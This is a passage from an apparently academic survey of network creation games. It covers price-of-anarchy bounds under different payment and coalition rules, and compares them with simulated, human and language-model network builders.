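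To bound the price of anarchy, Demaine and colleagues again count how many agents must be near each agent. Suppose every agent has at least Y agents within k steps. In the 2003 game, agent u considers only its own savings when deciding whether to build a link to a distant centre. Here the link also shortens the routes of the Y agents around u, and everyone who benefits can help pay for it. If the link is still missing, at most α/(2Y) agents would be reached through it, so there must be many more centres than in the 2003 game. Unless some agent already has more than half of all agents within 4k + 2 steps, each agent has at least Y² · n/α agents within 5k + 3 steps.

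At α = n, the guaranteed number is squared in each round, from 4 to 16, 256 and 65,536. The number of rounds therefore grows like log log n, compared with √log n in the 2003 game. Distances are then at most a fixed power of log n, and the price of anarchy is at most of the order of (log n)^3.32 for α up to n. For larger α, the exponent is at most about 3.6, and the bound is constant once α exceeds roughly n(log n)^7.2.

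These results describe growth as the number of agents n increases, and they are of little use for networks of ordinary size. For a million agents, (log₂ n)^3.32 is about 21,000. Joint payment also helps less when the host graph forbids some links, because the worst ratio is then on the order of n^(1/3), compared with √n when the buyer pays alone.

### Coalitions that rebuild the network

A collaborative equilibrium is stable against changes by any group to a single link. A strong equilibrium of the 2003 game is also stable against groups that change all their members' links at once. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009) prove in *Strong price of anarchy* that the total cost of such a network is at most twice the optimum when α is at least 2.

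All the agents that pay for at least one link could jointly build a shallow tree. They choose a root, if possible one that pays for nothing, and each buys a link to it. They can then divide the links to the remaining agents among themselves without anyone buying more links than before. Each buyer is one step from the root, two steps from other buyers and at most three steps from everyone else, so its distance cost is at most 3n − 5. If every buyer had a higher distance cost in the original network, they would all gain from the change. In a strong equilibrium, at least one buyer must therefore have a distance cost of at most 3n − 5, and this limits the social cost as it does for Nash equilibria.

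The bound of 2 holds even at link prices near n, where nobody has proved a constant bound for Nash equilibria. But the coalition in the proof may include every agent, and Andelman and colleagues leave open what smaller coalitions can achieve. Demaine and colleagues object that strong equilibrium effectively forces near-optimal networks by letting all agents change all their links at once.

Janus and de Keijzer show that the bound cannot fall below 3/2, so the worst ratio lies between 3/2 and 2. In their example, a root and its partners pay for links to many outer agents, and almost all pairs are four steps apart. At α = 2n, the network costs about 6n² and a star about 4n², yet no coalition can improve on it. Two later papers on bilateral games cite 3/2 as an upper bound, but Janus and de Keijzer prove it only as a lower bound.

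Janus and de Keijzer prove that for every α there is a number of agents for which coalitions can keep making improving moves forever. But if the agents start from a tree and α is between 2 and n/2, some sequence of improving moves ends in a strong equilibrium.

### How much cooperation consent requires

Friedrich and colleagues ask how much cooperation agents need to avoid inefficient outcomes in the bilateral game. They first study stable trees, allowing one more kind of joint change at a time. Every agent that takes on a new link must benefit from the change as a whole, but an agent that loses a link cannot block it.

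Swaps already help a great deal. In the network of chains, the centre can replace its link to the first agent of a chain with a link to the fifth. The centre still pays for 1,000 links, and its total distance to that chain falls from 55 to 35. The fifth agent pays 250 for the new link and saves 39,964 in distance, because it is now four steps closer to everyone outside its chain. When agents can make such swaps, a stable tree costs at most 2 + 2 log₂ α times the optimum.

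Ratios of order log α occur, for example, in balanced binary trees with high link prices. Each agent in such a tree already has a link to the best-placed agent in each branch below it, so it has no reason to swap links, and coalitions of two agents can't gain by deviating either.

Friedrich and colleagues next let an agent rebuild all its links at once, with the consent of every new partner. This reduces the ratio to at most 4 when α is at most √n and the tree has more than 15 agents. For α above n^(1/2+ε), the ratio can still be on the order of log α. An agent deep in the tree can offer to build many useful links to win over an agent near the root. But the agent near the root still has to pay α for an additional link, and the offer may be worth less than that to it.

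With coalitions of three, the agent nearer the root can swap a link instead of adding one. Suppose two long branches start at the same agent. An agent partway down one branch replaces its link to the next agent below with a link to the agent at the end of its branch, and that end agent links to the end of the other branch. Both end agents move much closer to the rest of the network. The agent partway down pays for as many links as before, and moves away from some agents in its own branch but closer to many in the other. If this change makes it worse off, the mirror-image change benefits its counterpart in the other branch. A stable tree can therefore have at most one long branch below any agent, and Friedrich and colleagues prove that such a tree costs at most 25 times the optimum at any link price.

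The results for networks with cycles apply only when coalitions of any size can change their links together. If every agent would be better off in some other network, they would all switch to it. In a stable network, at least one agent therefore has a cost no higher than that of the worst-off agent in any given alternative. A balanced tree is a good alternative to compare against because it spreads the costs evenly. For α of at least n log n, a binary tree gives a bound of 5. For α up to n^(1−ε), a tree with more branches at each agent gives 3 + 2/ε. Between these ranges, the bound is on the order of log n / log log log n.

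The method cannot give a constant at α = n. Short distances require some agents to have many links, and in the bilateral game these agents must pay their share of each link. In the 2003 game, other agents can pay for a hub's links, so coalitions can always agree on a shallow tree.

### When link lengths differ

*Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand, 2025) extends this analysis to host graphs with link lengths, where the agent at each end of a link of length w pays αw. If lengths are arbitrary, the price of anarchy is between α + 1 and 2(α + 1), whether agents act in pairs or in coalitions of any size.

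Coalitions do not help in this model because their members can coordinate links but cannot pay one another. In one of the paper's examples, α = 10 and 99 agents have links of length 0 among themselves. An outside agent has a link of length 11 to one of them, although it could have a link of length 1 to any of the other 98. The short link would save the outside agent 1,090, but the agent at the other end would pay 10 for the link and save 10 in distance, so it has no reason to agree. The network with the long link costs 11 times the optimum.

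When lengths obey the triangle inequality and α is at most n, allowing coalitions of any size reduces the ratio from order α to order √α. In the proof, agents close to a central point first build a tree in which each has only a few links. Agents farther out then link to different members of this group, so that no member pays for more than two of the new links. Cooperation is certain to help only when α is below about n^(4/3). When α is at least n², the ratio is of order n for every kind of coalition that Gawendowicz and colleagues consider. They believe that coalitions must include a fixed share of all agents to prevent high ratios, whereas coalitions of three agents are enough for trees with links of equal length.

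### Choosing the rules

The table compares the rules for the sum game. Where both ends pay, α is the price for each end.

| Who pays | Changes a stable network must withstand | Price of anarchy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| the buyer | one agent changes its own links | constant except near α = n, where it is at most 2^O(√log n) | Demaine and colleagues; Àlvarez and Messegué |
| the buyer | any coalition changes its links | at most 2 for α of 2 or more | Andelman and colleagues |
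| anyone who contributes | any coalition changes its payments for one link | at most a fixed power of log n | Demaine and colleagues |
| both ends | one agent drops a link, or two add one | of the order of √α or n/√α, whichever is smaller | Demaine and colleagues |
| both ends, trees only | swaps of one link | at most 2 + 2 log₂ α | Friedrich and colleagues |
| both ends, trees only | any change by up to three agents | at most 25 | Friedrich and colleagues |
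| both ends | any coalition changes its links | constant, except between n^(1−ε) and n log n | Friedrich and colleagues |
| both ends, arbitrary lengths | any coalition changes its links | between α + 1 and 2(α + 1) | Gawendowicz and colleagues |

Rule-setters, such as regulators or protocol designers, can influence the worst outcome without choosing any link. Friedrich and colleagues recommend contracts that let agents swap links, or let three agents change their links together, instead of allowing only single additions and removals. In the network of chains, the centre would accept a link to the fifth agent as a replacement but not as an addition. Their evidence for small coalitions covers only trees, and nobody has shown that three agents are enough in networks with cycles.

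Letting agents pay each other's share of a link's cost would address the refusals more directly. The outer agent in the network of chains could cover the centre's loss of 225 and still gain more than 89,000. Dropping the consent rule would have a similar effect in theory, but only where a link costs the other agent nothing, unlike a friendship, which takes up both people's time no matter who wanted it first.

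## Tests of the model against simulated, human and AI network builders

The results so far hold for agents that follow the game's rules exactly. Researchers have also studied networks built by communication protocols, paid volunteers or language models. Few of these studies charge the builders for both links and distance, so most test only part of the model.

### Simulated overlay networks

In an overlay network, computers relay messages for one another over the internet through links, which are connections that pairs of computers keep open. In *Characterizing Selfishly Constructed Overlay Routing Networks*, Chun, Fonseca and colleagues (2004) let each computer choose links to lower its own cost, whereas overlay designers usually assume that every computer follows the protocol.

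Chun and colleagues' first simulation had 20 agents, and every possible link had length one. The agents started from a random connected network and took turns. On its turn, an agent compared all 2^19 = 524,288 sets of links it could build and picked the one with the lowest cost. The researchers used 50 starting networks for each setting and tried three pricing rules.

| Price of a link to agent j | Networks the agents built | Two random agents fail | The two best-connected agents fail |
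|---|---|---|---|
| α for every j | complete network, star or tree, depending on α | most pairs stay connected | a star falls apart |
| α times a random number fixed for j | everyone links to the few cheapest agents | most pairs stay connected | the network falls apart once the cheap core is gone |
| α times the number of links j has | similar numbers of links for everyone, longer routes | more pairs lose contact | many pairs stay connected |

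The first rule is the one used in the 2003 game, and the results agree with the theory. The agents built complete networks when α was below 1 and stars when it was between about 2 and 15. At higher values of α, they built trees in which most agents had a single link.

The star is stable and has the lowest social cost at every price from 2 upwards, which rules out Chun and colleagues' suggestion that it becomes too expensive to maintain at high prices. Agents probably get stuck in other networks before they reach the star. If a minor hub paid for an agent's only link, that agent has to buy a new one to join the main hub. With 20 agents, the new link saves at most 18 steps, so at α = 60 the agent stays where it is. Kawald and Lenzner's simulated agents almost always built stars, but those simulations never set α above n.

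Under the third rule, popular agents are expensive to link to, and stars never formed. At α = 2, many of the final networks gave every agent exactly three links. These networks best withstood random failures and attacks, but they had longer routes. As α rose, the total cost under this rule moved further from the lowest cost Chun and colleagues could find.

The second simulation places 100 agents in a computer-generated model of the internet's physical network. Distance is the delay of a message, about 328 milliseconds for an average pair. An agent can no longer compare every set of links, so it tests only two changes. It drops its least useful link if that lowers its cost, then contacts one random agent and adds a link to it if that would cut its total delay by more than α. The final networks therefore need not be Nash equilibria. Two protocols for real overlays, Narada and Gossamer, work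 similarly.

At α = 2,000, a new link has to save about 20 milliseconds per destination to be worth adding. With no limit on links per agent, a few hubs connected most of the others, and removing the best-connected agents broke the network into pieces. With a limit of ten links per agent, routes were slower, but the network did not depend on any small group of agents to stay connected. The densest of these networks used about 8% of all possible links.

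### Stars and trees compared with real networks

According to *Behavioral Experiments on a Network Formation Game* (Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik, 2012), large social and technological networks tend to have short distances, many triangles and a few nodes with far more links than the rest. A star has short distances and one extreme hub, but no triangles. Above α = 2n, every stable network is a tree, and trees have no triangles. The internet is not a tree, because many operators buy connections to two or more others so that one failure does not cut them off.

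Chun and colleagues found one resemblance to the internet in their second simulation. At α = 200, the share of agents with more than d links fell exponentially as d increased. At α = 2,000, it fell roughly as a power of d, as researchers have often reported for the internet's autonomous systems. Chun and colleagues suspect that other physical networks would give the same result, but they did not use measured delays. Their network of 100 agents was also too small to distinguish a power law from similar curves.

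*Selfish Creation of Social Networks* changes the price of a link to make the model more realistic. Both agents must agree to the link, and its price rises with how far apart they would be without it, so linking to a friend of a friend costs less than linking to a stranger. In the 2003 game both links cost α, although the link to someone far away usually shortens distances more. Simulated agents with the new prices built networks with all three properties: short distances, many triangles and numbers of links per agent that seemed to follow a power law.

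*Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies another variant, in which an agent pays α for each link it buys and a penalty of 1 for every agent more than two steps away. The idea is that people benefit from their friends and from friends of friends, but hardly from anyone beyond. In a connected stable network, no two agents are more than three steps apart, whatever the link price and the number of agents.

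Short distances no longer guarantee a low social cost in this variant. Suppose α = 2 and five core agents form a cycle. Each of 20 other agents buys links to three of the five, and every combination of three occurs twice. Any two combinations overlap, so everyone is within two steps of everyone else. An outer agent would save 2 by dropping a link, but at least two others would then be too far away. The network has 65 links and costs 130, compared with 48 for a star. De la Haye and colleagues prove that larger versions are also stable and that the ratio grows at least like log(n/α).

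### Payment channels

Users of Bitcoin's Lightning Network fund its links themselves. Two users lock up money in a shared channel and can then pay each other without recording every payment on the blockchain. Users who don't share a channel pay each other through intermediaries, who may charge a fee.

Avarikioti, Heimbach, Wang and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Ride the Lightning*, model a payment channel network as a network creation game with a new cost function. An agent pays to open channels and to have intermediaries forward its payments, and it earns money by forwarding others' payments. They work out the prices and fees at which simple networks such as the star are stable.

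A short calculation shows how the income from fees changes the result. Let α be the price of a channel, c the fee an agent pays per intermediary and b what an intermediary earns per payment, and let everyone pay everyone else once. The complete network is stable if α is at most c, because dropping a channel saves α and adds one fee. In a star whose centre has opened all the channels, an outer agent could open channels to the other n − 2 outer agents. It would then save n − 2 fees and become a second centre, taking over half of the (n − 2)(n − 3) payments that the others send one another. The star is therefore stable only if

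α ≥ c + b(n − 3)/2.

With 100 agents and b = c = 1, the star is stable only if the price of a link is at least 49.5. Without fee income, the threshold would be 1, as in the 2003 game. At prices between 1 and 49.5, neither the star nor the complete network is stable, because agents want to open rival hubs.

Being the centre also becomes attractive. At α = 49.5, the centre pays about 4,900 for its channels and earns 9,702 in fees, whereas a centre in the 2003 game earns nothing for carrying other agents' traffic. When b = c, fees cancel out across the group because each fee one agent pays is another agent's income. The social cost then depends only on the number of channels, so every tree is optimal.

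### People who pay for links

Kearns and colleagues ran experiments in which groups of 36 people built a network to solve a task. Each person chose red or blue and could see only the choices of the people they were linked to. If all 36 agreed on a colour within one minute, each received at least $1, and up to $4 if it was the colour that person preferred. Otherwise nobody received anything. Most games began without links, and anyone could buy one at a fixed price without the other person's consent. To help them choose, people could see how many links each of the others had and how far away they were.

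The groups reached agreement in only 44% of 171 games, compared with 68% of 81 earlier games on networks supplied by the researchers. Higher link prices made agreement less likely, as the first session's games without initial links show.

| Price per link | Games that ended in agreement | Average distance in the networks built |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 67% | 1.32 |
| $0.10 | 38% | 1.87 |
| $0.25 | 14% | 2.38 |

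Every group that started without links connected everyone, but spent more than necessary. When a link cost $0.25, the rules let each person buy at most three, and the groups bought 59% of the links allowed, or about 64 per game. A star would have connected everyone with 35 links, so the groups bought nearly twice as many as they needed. Their average distance was still longer than the star's 1.94.

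The networks people built seem to have made it hard for them to agree on a colour. Kearns and colleagues tested whether people had instead had too little time to both build a network and agree, or whether those who had spent money on links had become stubborn about their preferred colour. They gave 18 of the worst networks to new participants, who could not buy links and only had to agree. The success rate was not significantly higher, even when the researchers restored the original payoffs.

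Kearns and colleagues think these networks relied too heavily on a few people. In their examples at the highest price, removing the best-connected person split the network into several parts. People in central positions were also more likely to get their preferred colour, so they may have used their position to hold out for it. A star depends even more on one person. It is the cheapest network in the 2003 game because the player at its centre relays every message at no charge and has no stake in the messages.

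Free-riding was common. At every price, at least roughly a fifth of participants bought no links. At the two lower prices, half the group paid for less than a tenth of the links. The more links people bought, the less they earned, with a correlation of −0.72. This fits the game's model of links as shared infrastructure, but the experiment had no distance cost, so distance mattered only if it made agreement harder.

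### Whether people form stars

*It's All About Connections* tests two versions of Bala and Goyal's model. In the one-way version, only the buyer of a link gains access to what the other side knows, and a wheel in which everyone buys one link is an equilibrium that leaves everyone equally well off. In the two-way version, both sides gain access, and the strictest form of equilibrium is a star whose centre pays for every link.

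Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour well in the one-way version, and participants moved towards it over time. It largely failed to predict behaviour in the two-way version, where participants also learned less. Raising the link price made equilibrium networks more common in the one-way version and less common in the two-way version. The study attributes much of the difference between the versions to unequal payoffs. Payoffs in a star can also be very unequal in the 2003 game if the centre pays for all the links.

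*In Search of Stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2009) is a closer test of the 2003 game, because benefits in its experiment decline with distance. The predicted equilibrium was again a star. When all participants were alike, the prediction failed completely. When one participant had cheaper links or was more valuable to the others, stars were frequent, often with that person in the centre. A difference between participants helps them settle who should be the centre. Identical agents have to settle this some other way, and in Kawald and Lenzner's simulations the order of moves and the random starting network determined the centre.

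People also form too few links when links are worth more than they cost. *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (Horvath, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants chose both their links and an amount of effort, and each person's effort made their partners' effort more productive. Participants put in more effort than the equilibrium for their network required, but earned less than in equilibrium because they had too few links. Lower link prices did not significantly increase the number of links, and larger groups lost more. Participants sought out those who made the most effort and ignored others who would also have been worth linking to. This mistake has no direct counterpart in the 2003 game, where an agent's value to others depends on its position.

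Cabrales, Pomares and colleagues (2026), in *Network formation with privately profitable but socially costly activity*, also find that people respond to incentives in the expected direction but miss the exact equilibrium. Their game has different payoffs from the 2003 game. Participants choose links, which both sides must agree to, and how many outside projects to take on, which raise their own payoffs but lower their partners'. In equilibrium, people take on more projects and form fewer links than is best for the group. Differences between treatments broadly matched this theory, but individual choices drifted towards the middle of the permitted range, especially when the equilibrium was at one end of it. Cabrales and colleagues suggest learning, random choice and coordination problems as possible causes.

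Nobody has shown that the drift carries over to the payoffs of the 2003 game. If it did, people would often miss equilibria such as the complete network and the star, which are at the ends of the range. A few extra links would raise the cost of a star only slightly.

### Language models that choose their own connections

None of the following studies of language-model agents includes a cost for distance between agents, and only one sets an explicit cost for links. They show which partners the agents prefer, but they cannot test the game's predictions about equilibria.

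In *ToMPO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), AI agents play a game with payoffs like those in Horvath's experiment. They choose partners, both agents pay a fixed amount for each link, and each agent then decides how much effort to invest. In the version with unequal agents and a cap on effort, none of the nine models tested reached more than 3.3% of the highest possible total payoff. In a second game, where agents formed groups without paying for links, the models reached between 44% and 88%. Some smaller models broke the rules, for example by giving five decisions in a game with six agents. The scores combine link and effort choices, so they do not show whether the agents built too few links. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

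Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, had eight AI agents play 16 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give each of them $0.10. It could then drop a neighbour or add a new one for free. In groups that mixed four models, the average number of neighbours rose from 2.5 to 5 when the network started sparse and random. When the average started at 6.25, out of a possible seven, it rose to 6.5 by the third round and stayed there. Groups of models that usually cooperated became denser, while groups of a less cooperative model, Gemma3, lost links. One would expect dense networks when links are free and partners are generous. The agents also had no reason to care about anyone beyond their direct neighbours, so they gained nothing from the shorter paths that hubs provide.

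When language models choose from a list of candidates, they favour partners who resemble them. Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, measured three tendencies on real social networks: linking to similar people, to friends of friends and to people who already have many links. Similarity had the strongest effect overall, and the preference for well-connected partners was weaker. On a network of Swarthmore College students, for example, the coefficient for well-connected partners was 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for Llama 3 70B.

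A preference for well-connected partners could produce hubs even if distance had no cost. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studies this with 100 LLM agents that answer questions together or debate. Each agent holds one of five pieces of evidence, so it needs information from others. One agent writes a short pitch to another, which accepts or refuses and decides how much communication to grant. A few agents ended up with many links, and stronger models usually became more central than weaker ones from the same family.

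Agents told to explain became more central in the network than agents told to verify, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. False claims spread further from central agents than from peripheral ones, so the position of unreliable agents affected the whole group.

Part of this concentration is built into the procedure. A central program selects which agents meet, and it more often selects types of agent that already have more communication. The receiving agent's prompt also names the model the other agent runs on, so a preference for stronger models may partly reflect their names. Zhang and Krishnamurthy attribute the hierarchy to both the selection rule and the agents' decisions. The agents do not pay for the communication they grant, and every step adds the same total amount to the network, so a high price cannot lead them to build less.

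*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents more freedom. Fifty agents with different personalities and their own memories can post publicly, send private messages or join group chats, and nobody gives them a goal. Alisch and colleagues ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then concentrated on a few. Only about 4% of the pairs that made contact formed lasting ties, defined as contact in at least seven consecutive hours.

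Of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour, 32 were stable across the ten runs. Some pairs formed again in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. This repeated pairing held only for the main combination of model and personalities. Other models built denser networks with more lasting pairs.

Like human networks, these networks have short distances, distinct communities and mostly mutual private messages. They do not resemble the stars of the 2003 game, and there is little reason to expect stars under these rules. Any agent can write to any other directly, so it never needs an intermediary, and only the attention its contacts take up limits their number.
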